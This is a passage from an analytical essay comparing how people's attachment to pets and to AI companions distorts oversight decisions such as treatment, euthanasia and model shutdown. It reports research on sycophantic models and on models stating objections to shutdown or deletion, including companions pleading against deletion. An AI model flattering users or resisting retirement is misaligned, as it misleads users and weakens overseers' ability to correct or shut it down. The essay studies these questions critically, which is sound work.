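OpenAI's expert testers are experienced model designers who spend a lot of time talking to each new version. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of the testers' vague unease. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

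By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

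In this case, users' approval misled the overseers. Approval is related to attachment but not the same: a user who presses thumbs-up has liked one answer and may not be attached to the model. The people who signed off on the update may have felt nothing for the model either. But the case shows how users' feelings can mislead an unattached overseer, who sees them as ratings and usage figures and may take those as evidence of quality. The figures would probably be even less reliable if many of the users were attached, though OpenAI's account includes no test of this.

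### Trials of attachment, trust and judgment

Flattery can distort a person's judgment in a single conversation, before any bond forms. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated its answers higher. In both experiments in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, those ratings were about 9% higher.

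Neither a warm, human-like style nor being told that the advice came from a person instead of an AI made a significant difference to how participants judged the conflict. Being told they were right did change their minds, and an AI with a cold style could do this as effectively as a friendly one.

A chatbot's warmth may have a small effect on how people judge its factual answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Some got a neutral chatbot, and others got one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions they answered correctly or on whether they checked the chatbot's answers elsewhere. Checking depended mainly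 on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it.

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied what happens over a longer period. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make the same model more or less eager for a relationship. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults were assigned at random to one of five versions of the model and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one session.

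The versions that sought a relationship produced more attachment than those that avoided one. On 100-point scales, participants who used them were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, felt 10 points better understood, and saw the AI as 14 points more like a friend than a tool. But they did not find it more helpful. The difference was 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and it stayed small throughout the month. This is good evidence that a growing bond does not improve a person's opinion of everything about a system.

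Other judgments did shift. Participants relied slightly more on the relationship-seeking versions (by 2.7 points), although they did not find them more helpful. They also became about 5 points more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious, though not after a single session. Among people whose AI had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version were 13 points more inclined to think, wrongly, that it remembered them. Giving the AI real memory had little effect on attachment.

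The trial cannot show whether attachment caused these shifts in judgment. Steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic, so flattery may have caused some of them. On standard tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though these tests covered a somewhat wider range of settings than the trial.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a comparable trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the end were also more emotionally dependent on it. Fang and colleagues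 treat this link as a hypothesis for later work because they did not vary trust, so it could be a cause of dependence, a result of it or neither.

In the trial, for the same amount of time spent, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed, and people assigned to personal topics were less dependent than those who could talk about anything, even though these designs sound the most likely to create dependence. These advantages faded among heavier users. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

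It was also not designed to test judgment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, lists the study's preregistered questions, which concern loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) does have a group without a chatbot, which played word games for three weeks while the other group used Replika, but its main question is how the app affects people's social lives.

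Asking users whether they trust a system may not help much, because "I trust it" can mean that a user feels safe confiding in it or that she believes what it tells her. Only the second is a judgment about its reliability. *Generative Confidants* (2026) suggests that attachment may be mistaken for emotional trust, and calls for research that separates the two.

A better test would let a bond form over several weeks, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues did. The researchers would then plant the same faults in every version, keep the level of flattery equal, and count how many faults each group noticed and how many it thought serious enough to correct. None of these trials did this, so the claim that attachment makes people underrate an AI system's dangers is still mostly an inference from research on pets and flattery.

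### What carers notice that strangers miss

Closeness also helps people notice suffering and change. Serpell accepts that seeing an animal as having feelings makes people more alert to its suffering, and points out that most animal protection activists in the United States own or have owned pets. Users of AI companions are also alert to changes that a stranger, with no earlier behavior to compare, would miss. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of risks in AI companionship, complained to an AI that had become less affectionate: "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you".

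Familiarity helped at OpenAI as well. The only people known to have sensed a problem before the April release were testers who had spent a long time with its models. They had the advantage of experience and knew how the model was supposed to behave, but they may not have been attached to it. An overseer who excluded everyone who knew a system well, for fear of bias, would lose people like them.

Attached users' reports probably depend on what they value in the system. They are likely to notice at once and object if a correction makes a companion less warm, but some will mistake a more flattering update for an improvement, as many people who tried the new GPT-4o seem to have done. This is only a tendency, since user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching the weekend before it withdrew that update.

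The owners of the flat-faced dogs could describe their dog's breathing in particular situations, but many answered wrongly when asked whether the dog had a breathing problem. This suggests that an overseer can use what users know by asking them what the system did when they disagreed with it, or what it said when they wanted to log off, and having someone else decide whether the answers show a fault.

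## Who speaks for an animal or a machine

People who know an AI system well may tell an overseer what they believe it wants, as well as what it did. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, did this publicly in 2022 for the company's LaMDA chatbot. Doctors and courts have long faced a similar problem, because many patients are too ill to choose their own treatment and someone else, whom lawyers call a surrogate, has to choose for them.

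### Substituted judgment and best interests

*Making Decisions about Our Animals' Health Care* (Hankin, 2009) describes the two standards American law gives surrogates. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under Maryland's statute, for example, the surrogate considers the patient's past statements, religious and moral beliefs, and reactions to someone else's similar treatment. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate weighs a treatment's benefits for the patient against its burdens, such as pain, side effects and a poor chance of recovery. State laws generally turn to best interests only when nobody can tell what the patient wanted.

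The two standards can lead to opposite decisions. A woman who refused blood transfusions all her life on religious grounds would get none under substituted judgment, but might well get one under best interests.

Substituted judgment makes little sense for someone who has never been able to form a view. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts tried to apply it to Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a mental age of under three. The court asked what he would choose if he were competent, while taking into account that he was not and never would be. In a later New York case, an expert witness compared this kind of question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

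The Massachusetts court upheld a decision to withhold chemotherapy from Saikewicz, as his guardian ad litem (a person a court appoints to represent someone's interests in a single case) had recommended. Its reasons included his age, the side effects, the low odds of remission and his inability to understand why people were hurting him. Hankin points out that these are really best-interests reasons.

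### How well relatives predict a patient's choice

Substituted judgment depends on relatives knowing what the patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies that tested this with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across 151 hypothetical scenarios, patients said whether they would want a treatment, such as a ventilator after a severe stroke, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

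Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's wishes no better than next of kin did, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who had not. Results on the value of discussion sometimes differ between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes one study in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. The median agreement in that review was 71%.

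A rule that uses no personal knowledge can predict a patient's treatment wishes as well as a relative can. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) built such a rule from surveys of the American public. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will end up able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Doctors in several other studies predicted worse than relatives, so the result does not support handing the decision to professionals.

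People misjudge their partner's wishes partly because they assume their partner wants what they want. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) reports that spouses were wrong 13% of the time in scenarios involving cognitive impairment and 26% in those involving physical pain, and that they projected their own preferences onto each other. People also tend to be overconfident. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over with what their partners had said. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On 11 questions about the end of life, respondents gave their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for an average of 5.1, and correctly judged whether something was important to their partner for an average of 8.6. The more confident respondents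 were also more accurate.

These couples had often spent decades together and could talk to each other as equals. A dog's owner has less evidence of what the dog would choose, and nobody can check the owner's prediction by asking the dog.

### What Hankin proposes for animals

A dog has preferences about food, walks and company, but it has never considered whether it would accept three months of chemotherapy for another year of life. Hankin therefore rejects substituted judgment for animals and proposes a modified best interests standard.

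The modifications can favour or oppose treatment. An animal cannot understand that a painful procedure is for its own good, and its short life limits what treatment can gain, so both count against treating it. But the animal may not dread the procedure beforehand or relive it afterwards, which makes treatment easier to justify. The standard differs most from human medicine in openly including the owner's interests, especially what the owner can afford.

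Hankin would normally let the owner, working with a vet, decide whether to euthanize an animal, and would use animal cruelty laws to stop extreme choices. The first choice these laws might stop is "convenience euthanasia", in which an owner has a healthy animal killed because, for instance, they are moving house. This limit mainly restrains owners who care too little. It does much less about an owner who keeps a dying animal alive out of love, because that owner sincerely believes this serves the animal's interests.

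*Veterinary ethics and companion animal euthanasia* (2024) draws on disability studies to argue that vets learn to count the suffering that a painless death prevents, but often not the good things an animal might still experience. It recommends that vets and owners look for what matters to the individual animal and let its preferences guide them where they can. This usefully corrects the best-interests standard, because an animal with no view about surgery can still show whether it enjoys its days. But someone has to interpret the signs, and pet owners often misread them.

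Including the owner's interests in decisions about a dog has an advantage that also applies to decisions about AI. An owner who can say "I can't bear to lose her yet" doesn't need to present this as the dog's wish. The vet can then give the owner's grief some weight and still assess separately how the dog is doing.

### When the surrogate will also suffer the loss

A surrogate may predict the patient's choice and then decide differently. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to imagine a life-threatening illness. The patient would die without treatment, but treatment could lead either to recovery or to being bedbound or unaware. The chance of recovery fell in steps from 90% to 10%. Participants said at what chance of recovery they would refuse treatment for themselves and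 for their partner, and at what chance they thought their partner would refuse it.

Their predictions were close to their own choices, as the research on projection would suggest. But on average they kept accepting treatment for their partner until the chance of recovery was nearly five percentage points below the level at which they thought the partner would refuse. This resembles the raised threshold of an attached overseer, because the surrogate refuses treatment later even though their view of the partner's wishes hasn't changed.

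Grief may explain some of this gap. In interviews that Batteux and colleagues cite, surrogates said they found it hard to set aside their own wish not to lose the person. But people also make more cautious medical choices for strangers than for themselves, so the gap could come from feeling responsible for someone else's life. The experiment did not separate these two explanations. People who had discussed the end of life with their partner felt they knew the partner's wishes better, but they were no more likely to follow their own prediction of what the partner would choose.

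Most surrogates seem to mean well. Those in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of software that predicts what a patient would want, but a recurring view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, rather than the patient's preferences.

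A surrogate who loves a patient may still ask to stop treatment that prolongs the patient's life. In the New York case, the mother of a 52-year-old man with terminal bladder cancer and a mental age of 18 months visited him nearly every day. She asked doctors to stop his blood transfusions because he disliked them and she wanted him to be comfortable. The court did not treat her devotion as settling the question. It ordered the transfusions to continue because they did not cause excessive pain and helped him keep his usual abilities.

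### What a model's objection to shutdown is worth

Unlike a dog, a chatbot can say whether it minds being shut down, but its answer depends on what its training has led it to treat as itself. Any substituted judgment based on that answer would therefore depend on the training too.

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models on different accounts of what the word "I" refers to. Each version learned one account from 1,200 short dialogues, which contained no preferences, intentions, value judgments or claims to consciousness. They then asked each version to approve or reject a maintainer's proposal to permanently end one feature of the system, with no effect on its performance.

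| What the model learned that "I" means | Proposal | Rise in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Delete every copy of them | 45 |
| The running process | End it and start a new one | 52 |
| Its family of models | Retire the whole series | 27 |
| Its goal | Replace the goal | 8 |
| Its preferences | Replace the preferences | 24 |

In 14 of the 20 comparisons involving something the models had not learned to identify with, they rejected the change less often than before, so they had not simply become more defensive. Versions that had learned to identify with their weights accepted their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would replace them, but 18% of the time if an unrelated model would.

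A developer could therefore produce a model that objects to its own retirement without training it to object. A model's statement that it is content to be switched off is no more trustworthy than an objection. Hao and Ho note that the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, bars self-preservation as an end in itself. A model trained to follow such rules may say it is content only because of that training.

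Other parts of training also affect the answer. Hao and Ho describe a 2026 study by Chua and colleagues in which training models to claim consciousness also changed their stated preferences about shutdown, deletion, monitoring and autonomy. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. In that paper's own test, a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and the paper cautions that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive to survive. A model may also resist shutdown because it has a task to finish, an explanation that *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) contrasts with emerging self-awareness.

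Companion apps add a persona and a long history with one user. Knox and colleagues cite reports of companions describing themselves as "hurt by or fearful of" deletion. The Replika user who worried about providing for a companion gave as a reason that "she tells me she will be alone". A plea like this can move people even when it comes from a robot they have just met, but its effect on them doesn't show whether it is true.

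The user may also have supplied the companion's answer. Suppose a woman spends a year telling her AI companion that it is alive and must be afraid of deletion. The app stores those conversations, and the model tends to agree with its users. When she asks whether it wants to go on living, it answers yes, and she reports this to the company as the companion's wish. Spouses also project their preferences onto each other, but a spouse can correct the mistake, while a sycophantic companion is more likely to confirm it.

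### How to test what a model says it wants

A more informative test would check a model's words against its behaviour. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. They then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms, where the letters in each room covered its favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. If a model really preferred certain topics, it should have chosen the letters about them and kept choosing them even at some disadvantage.

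Claude Opus 4 mostly acted on its stated preferences. When the rooms were free, it read an average of 4.6 letters on its favourite topics and about two of each other kind. It still read letters on its favourite topics most often when their room cost ten times as much to enter as the room of criticism. Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured its stated topics when the rooms were free, but switched to the criticism when that room paid the most coins. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference for its stated topics even when the rooms were free. They made up 26% of the letters it read, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

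The switch to coins is hard to interpret because nobody had told the models what the coins were for. In a second experiment, the models answered a well-being questionnaire, and their answers generally changed when the researchers altered the prompt without changing its meaning. Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare, and they assumed for the experiment that the models might be capable of having welfare.

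Neither experiment asked about shutdown, but the same approach would work. Testers could ask the question many times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and without the companion's persona or the user's chat history. They could ask separately about an overnight pause, retirement with the weights kept, and permanent deletion, since a model that gives the same alarmed answer to all three is probably reacting to the word "shutdown". They could then test whether the model would give up something it otherwise seeks if doing so prevented the outcome it says it fears. Anthropic, which has begun interviewing models before retiring them, could add these checks to its interviews.

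Passing such tests would rule out some bad explanations, such as a leading question or a random answer, but it would not prove that the model has an interest in surviving. Hao and Ho's models behaved fairly consistently across several scenarios, but the researchers knew exactly which dialogues had produced the behaviour. Nobody dismisses a person's wish to live because evolution explains it, but there is good independent reason to think that people can be harmed. For a model, testers would also need some reason to think that its training would not have produced the same words and choices in a system with no interests, and nobody has a good test for that yet.

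### The dispute over moral status

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance of conscious or robustly agentic AI in the near future. They say companies should start assessing their systems for consciousness and agency, and prepare for the possibility that some systems have interests. They do not claim that present systems are definitely conscious, and they warn against attributing too much to AI as well as too little.

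Safety measures such as confining AI systems, monitoring them, altering their values and shutting them down would raise serious ethical questions if the systems had interests. *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), by Long, Sebo and Toni Sims, concludes that there is a moderately strong tension between the two and recommends looking for measures that serve both. One plausible example is keeping a system's weights after an emergency shutdown.

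Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries about the opposite mistake, that people will treat AI as conscious without any evidence that it is. In his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argues that developers could soon build AI that seems conscious in every outward respect. He expects many users to believe it is conscious and campaign for its rights and welfare, which he thinks would distract from the interests of people and animals. He considers work on model welfare premature and dangerous, and wants companies to avoid designing systems that appear to have feelings or a self.

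In the threshold model, a person's position in this dispute can greatly change the risk at which they act. In the earlier worked example, the harm is 100, the legitimate loss is 10 and the threshold is 10%. If q is the chance that the system has interests that shutdown would damage, and W is the size of that damage, the legitimate loss becomes 10 + q × W. Someone who accepts Suleyman's view sets q at or near zero and still acts when the risk reaches about 10%. Someone who puts q at 5% and W at 20 acts at 11%. An attached user who is certain that the companion would suffer a loss of 20 waits until the risk is 30%.

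In this example, the user's certainty matters far more than the disagreement between the experts. That changes if the possible damage is very large, perhaps because the system runs in millions of copies. With W at 1,000, even a 5% chance raises the threshold to 60%. Suleyman's concern is strongest here, because a small and untestable probability could then block a shutdown that people badly need. Long and Sebo could reply that it is no better to set the probability at zero because the result is inconvenient. W is also much smaller if developers keep the weights and can restart the system, at least if the weights are what matters. W could even be negative, since a system that suffers while it runs might be better off stopped.

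If Long and Sebo are right, someone should speak for the system, preferably in a role like the guardian ad litem's in the Saikewicz case. That person would need access to the model's training and to many users' conversations, and should not depend on the system for company or income. A developer has its own reasons to retire an old model or keep a profitable one. A second AI might not be neutral either, since researchers have begun to study cases where models act to preserve other models.

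If Suleyman is right, there is nobody to speak for, though users can still speak for themselves about their own loss.

Families usually decide for human patients even though they predict patients' wishes poorly. Shalowitz and colleagues explain that relying on families respects their place in the patient's life, may comfort them, and seems to be what patients want. It was also supposed to give patients the treatment they would have chosen. Respect and comfort apply to some extent to an attached user, but they concern the user's interests, not the system's. The other two reasons would require knowing what the model wants, and the user is poorly placed to find out. She knows one character from one set of conversations, which she helped to write, and another user's companion on the same model may say it would welcome being shut down.

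## Why treatment goes on too long

The owner of a sick animal usually makes a series of decisions about its care over weeks or months, and each time she can postpone the decision to end its life. In an invented example, a vet finds in March that Ruth's thirteen-year-old cat, Tilly, has cancer, and Ruth agrees to chemotherapy. Tilly rallies in the spring but declines over the summer, and Ruth has her put to sleep in September. Ruth later thinks she should have done so several weeks earlier. Researchers have studied every stage of cases like this, mostly by asking different owners about different stages.

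### Diagnosis

Ruth's first choice depends on what treatment she thinks a cat should have. Corr, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Cat and dog owners' expectations and attitudes towards advanced veterinary care*, surveyed 2,117 owners in Britain, Austria and Denmark. Of these, 58.4% agreed that their pet should have access to the same treatments as human patients, and 63.6% wanted their vet to offer the most advanced treatment available. They then tested whether the owners' age, sex, income, insurance, living situation, type of pet and score on the Lexington attachment scale predicted these attitudes.

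Attachment was the most consistent predictor of whether owners wanted human-standard treatment for their pets. More attached owners were more likely to want it in all three countries, while income and insurance mattered only in some countries and for some questions. An owner like Ruth therefore probably arrives at the clinic expecting some kind of treatment.

The link may be weaker than it looks. The attachment scale includes the statement that pets should have the same rights and privileges as family members, which is close to asking whether they should have the same treatment as people. Some of the correlation could come from owners giving the same opinion twice. Answers also differed greatly by nationality, with 70.9% of British owners but only 35.8% of Danish owners wanting the same treatments for their pets as for people. The questions were hypothetical, and some respondents may never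 have nursed a sick animal.

Owners can also want treatment to be available without wanting it to continue no matter how much the animal suffers. In Austria, more attached owners were more likely to say that advanced care had gone "too far" and put animals through too much.

### Treatment

After the second dose Tilly eats better, so a third seems sensible. After the third she is tired, but the vet has warned Ruth to expect that. At each appointment Ruth decides whether to give one more dose, and there is usually a good reason to give it.

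Owners can see the total cost of treatment very differently afterwards. *Learning to Live Without Him in My Home* (Kogan, Currin-McCulloch et al., 2026) quotes an owner who spent $14,000 on chemotherapy that "probably bought him no additional time", but who still thought the vets could have done nothing differently. Some owners may continue a failing treatment because of what they have already put into it (escalation of commitment). This is hard to distinguish from ordinary hope, and Kogan and colleagues did not try to.

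For *What Would You Do?* (2021), Littlewood, Beausoleil and colleagues interviewed 14 New Zealanders who had recently had an old or chronically ill cat put to sleep. At least half had hoped that the cat would improve. Many had coaxed their cats to eat with favourite foods, hand-feeding or appetite stimulants, and a few had resorted to force-feeding. One owner force-fed a cat for several weeks, while it got worse and fought harder, before deciding that the feeding had become "torture".

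### Decline

These owners relied on loss of appetite more than any other sign. When a cat refused its favourite food, its owner usually decided soon after to end its life. Hand-feeding may get a cat through a bad week, but it probably also hides this sign. If Ruth spoon-feeds Tilly through August, she can still tell herself that Tilly is eating.

Several of the New Zealand owners missed a slow decline until a friend or relative pointed it out, and many found pain hard to recognise. *Factors Influencing Decision-Making in Companion Animal Euthanasia* (Kiss, Möller and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 228 people who had taken part in a decision to euthanize a pet. To judge the animal's quality of life, 53.5% had relied on their own observation, 39.2% on a vet's advice and only 7.3% on a structured scale.

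An owner may see clearly that a pet is declining and still be unable to face its death. Three of the New Zealand owners had cancer themselves, and had grown closer to their cats while both were ill at home. One of them, who was dying, said there was "too much death in the household" and that a year earlier she would have acted sooner. Two-thirds of the owners found it hard to face their cat's death, and Littlewood and colleagues report that an unspecified number admitted to prolonging the decision because of this.

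This is the most direct evidence that a bond can delay euthanasia, because the owners described their own delay. But they described it to an interviewer afterwards, and a grieving owner may blame herself for a delay that a vet would have thought reasonable. The sample was also selective, because owners could take part only if they let the researchers interview their vet too. This probably excluded people who had fallen out with their vet.

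### The search for the right time

By late August Ruth accepts that she will have to end Tilly's life, and she now has to decide when. Kogan and colleagues found that choosing the time was the most prominent difficulty for owners. They surveyed 802 Americans who had made end-of-life decisions for a dog or cat in the previous two years, then analysed written answers from 143 of them, chosen at random.

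Many of the owners were looking for a perfect moment, late enough that the animal would lose no good days and early enough that it would not suffer. That moment is very hard to find when the decline is uneven. One owner had to hold down a dog that seemed improved and happy on the day of its euthanasia. Another could not rule out that her pet would recover with more time, but knew that more time would mean more suffering. If Ruth is waiting until she has no doubts, every good morning gives her a reason to wait longer.

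Families delay too. One woman thought her pet was suffering, but her husband could not say goodbye until it was clear the animal would otherwise die painfully within two or three days. When everyone in a household has to agree, the person least ready to let go in effect decides when treatment ends.

Vets contributed by being slow to bring up the end of the animal's life. Most owners said that they or their relatives, not the vet, had started that conversation. Of the owners whose conversation began only after a marked decline or in a crisis, 38% thought it had come too late. Two owners accused their vets of "beating around the bush", and another thought hers had been afraid to tell the truth at an appointment a week earlier.

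Of the full sample, 34.8% reported regret, although 83.7% were satisfied with the experience overall. Regret does not measure delay, since some people regretted acting too soon and others regretted where or how the animal died. One owner wished she had booked her appointment for 9 a.m. instead of noon. Kogan and colleagues also recruited through three companies that provide end-of-life care, and 94.4% of the animals had died by euthanasia. Owners who put off the decision until the animal died naturally would rarely appear in such a sample, so it may miss some of the longest delays.

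### The choice

Ruth has the legal power to decide. Most countries treat a pet as its owner's property, and a vet who disagrees with Ruth can usually only advise her. In New Zealand, however, the Animal Welfare Act requires a vet to destroy a severely injured or sick animal without delay if the owner refuses to have it destroyed and does not seek a second opinion within a reasonable time. Tilly's slow illness might not count as severe until very near the end.

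Owners often go to the vet with their minds nearly made up. In the New Zealand interviews, the vet's most important role was to confirm that the owner was doing the right thing. This can go wrong if the vet thinks the owner should raise the subject. Ruth takes the vet's silence to mean that Tilly still has time, while the vet assumes Ruth is not ready to talk.

Veterinary technicians do much of the nursing in a clinic, and one quoted in *The newly credentialed veterinary technician* says she often sees animals whose owners have let them suffer too long. The vet she works with rarely tells owners that it is time for euthanasia. Some animals come back days later to be put down, or are already dead. She wants to speak up but feels that it is not her place.

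Money can shorten treatment or prolong it. Ruth may stop because she cannot afford another scan, or go on because the clinic keeps proposing one. One owner in the American study, whose diabetic dog was in liver failure, complained that her vet wanted only to run expensive tests and never mentioned the dog's quality of life. A friend who was also a vet finally raised the subject. We can't tell from the owner's account whether the first vet was thinking of income or found a test easier to discuss than death.

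### Futile treatment and the people who carry it out

Treatment is futile once its goals can no longer be reached. Clinician's Brief distinguishes treatment that is unlikely to work from treatment that would bring a benefit of poor quality even if it worked. Tilly's last dose would be the first kind if it had a one-in-twenty chance of giving her a good month, and the second if it were almost certain to give her a month of lying in a cage.

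Even doctors disagree on how unlikely a benefit must be for a treatment to be futile. The Japanese survey *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?* asked 401 doctors for the chance of success below which they consider a treatment futile. The answers ranged from 0 to 80%, with a median of 10%, and 41.4% of the doctors named no figure. Counts of futile treatment in animals therefore depend on what each respondent means by "futile".

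In a 2022 survey led by Nathan Peterson of Cornell University, 99.2% of 477 veterinary clinicians, nearly all of them board-certified specialists, said they had encountered futile care, and 42.4% said they encountered it more than six times a year. Specialists see the sickest animals, so the figures for ordinary practices may be lower.

Most of them did not think it was always a mistake. As Clinician's Brief reports, 70.9% said futile care could be appropriate. Moses, Peterson and Boyd, in *Veterinarians Often Provide Futile Care. Doing So Comes at a Cost*, list the commonest reasons for giving it:

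- The owner needs time to arrive before the animal is put to sleep.
- The owner wants to have tried every option.
- The owner does not understand how ill the animal is.

Keeping a sedated cat alive for three hours so that her owner can hold her seems easy to defend, but giving her another round of chemotherapy because her owner has misunderstood the prognosis does not. In that case, the right response is to explain the prognosis again. Moses, Peterson and Boyd also describe an old orange tabby who had spent days barely responsive in an oxygen cage. He was due for more chemotherapy against the advice of his cancer specialist and his palliative care vet.

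In the same survey, 76.2% of respondents agreed that futile care sometimes benefits owners. Under Hankin's standard for animals, which explicitly includes the owner's interests, that benefit would carry some weight. But the interests of the people who carry out the treatment are easy to overlook.

Treatment that goes on too long causes veterinary technicians moral distress. *Moral distress, resilience and human spirituality in the veterinary clinic* traces the term to the ethicist Andrew Jameton, who in 1984 defined it as knowing the right thing to do when doing it is nearly impossible. Researchers first described it in hospital nurses, who, much like veterinary technicians, carry out decisions that others make.

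In early 2023 an American veterinarians' association surveyed its members about futile treatment, and 1,944 of roughly 8,500 replied. The Medical Futility Blog's *Futile Veterinary Treatments Are Ubiquitous & Frequent* (2025) reports that most respondents defined futility as continuing treatment when the animal's suffering cannot be controlled, a stricter test than a low chance of success.

| Technicians' experience of futile treatment | Share of respondents |
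|---|---|
| Had encountered it | 97.8% |
| Had provided it | 94.7% |
| Had acted against their conscience in providing it to a dying animal | 80.8% |
| Felt moderate to severe stress from providing it | 76.9% |
| Had considered leaving their job because of it | 48.7% |

Only 22% of the members replied, and those upset by the subject were probably the most likely to reply. But even if none of the others had ever thought of leaving, about 11% of all members had. Most technicians also agreed that futile treatment is sometimes appropriate, so they were not objecting to every extra day of care.

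In an earlier study of almost 900 North American vets by Moses and Boyd, 69% had felt moderate to severe distress at being unable to give animals the care they thought was right. Futile care distressed them more than any other clinical situation, including requests to put down animals whose owners could not or would not pay.

Moral distress may be less severe elsewhere. *Willing but Unable* reports an average score of 86 out of 416 among Italian vets and calls it quite low, though conflict with owners caused slightly more distress than other sources. The score combines many causes of distress, so it does not contradict what the technicians said about futile treatment.

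### Does attachment cause the delay?

When Kiss and colleagues asked owners what had influenced their decision to euthanize, 69.3% chose emotional attachment, compared with 21.9% who chose advice from family or friends and 3.9% who chose money. They suggest that attachment may contribute to delay.

However, they did not ask owners which way it had influenced them. An owner who put her dog to sleep early because she could not bear to see it in pain would have ticked the same box as one who waited a month too long. Only 5.7% chose animal welfare, yet quality of life and welfare was the most common theme when owners could comment in their own words. Perhaps many took the question to be about influences other than the animal's condition. The sample was also mostly German and recruited through social media, where people with strong feelings about a pet's death are more likely to respond.

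In *A Time to Say Goodbye* (2022), Vonk, Bouma and Dijkstra came closer to testing the claim by asking 1,542 people who had euthanized a cat or dog how advanced the illness or injury was when they decided. The researchers expected people with more empathy for animals to act earlier, to spare the animal suffering, but those people reported acting later. *Predicting end-of-life and surrender decisions and grief following companion animal loss*, a later set of slides by Vonk, suggests one explanation, which is that empathy goes with a belief in the sanctity of life.

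Empathy for animals in general is different from a bond with one animal, though. The researchers had also predicted that people with more positive attitudes towards pets would decide later, but found no such effect. They did not measure how attached each person had been to the animal that died, which Vonk says future studies should do. No published study appears to have compared an owner's attachment to a particular animal with when the owner actually ended its life.

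In the same study, cat owners decided later than dog owners, even though most research, according to Corr and colleagues, finds that people are more attached to dogs. If attachment were the main cause of delay, dog owners should have decided later. A likelier explanation is that cats show illness less openly, so their owners find out later.

The decision also depends heavily on the animal's condition. The Dog Aging Project, a large American study of pet dogs, collected reports on 2,570 deaths, of which 85.4% were by euthanasia. *Analysis of 2570 responses to Dog Aging Project End of Life Survey* found that, compared with unassisted death, euthanasia was associated with illness, more symptoms and a lower quality of life. Owners answered after their dog had died, so some may have remembered its last weeks as worse because they had chosen to end its life. Still, most owners act when an animal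 is very ill, and a bond probably affects how soon they act more often than whether they act.

To test properly whether attachment delays euthanasia, researchers would measure owners' attachment while their animals were healthy and then follow the animals. Vets who did not know the attachment scores would record when each animal's suffering could no longer be relieved, and the researchers would count the days from then until euthanasia. They would also control for income, access to a vet and how bluntly the vet had spoken. Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to believe owners who say that love made them wait, but nobody can say how much of the delay love explains.

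### Animals killed too early

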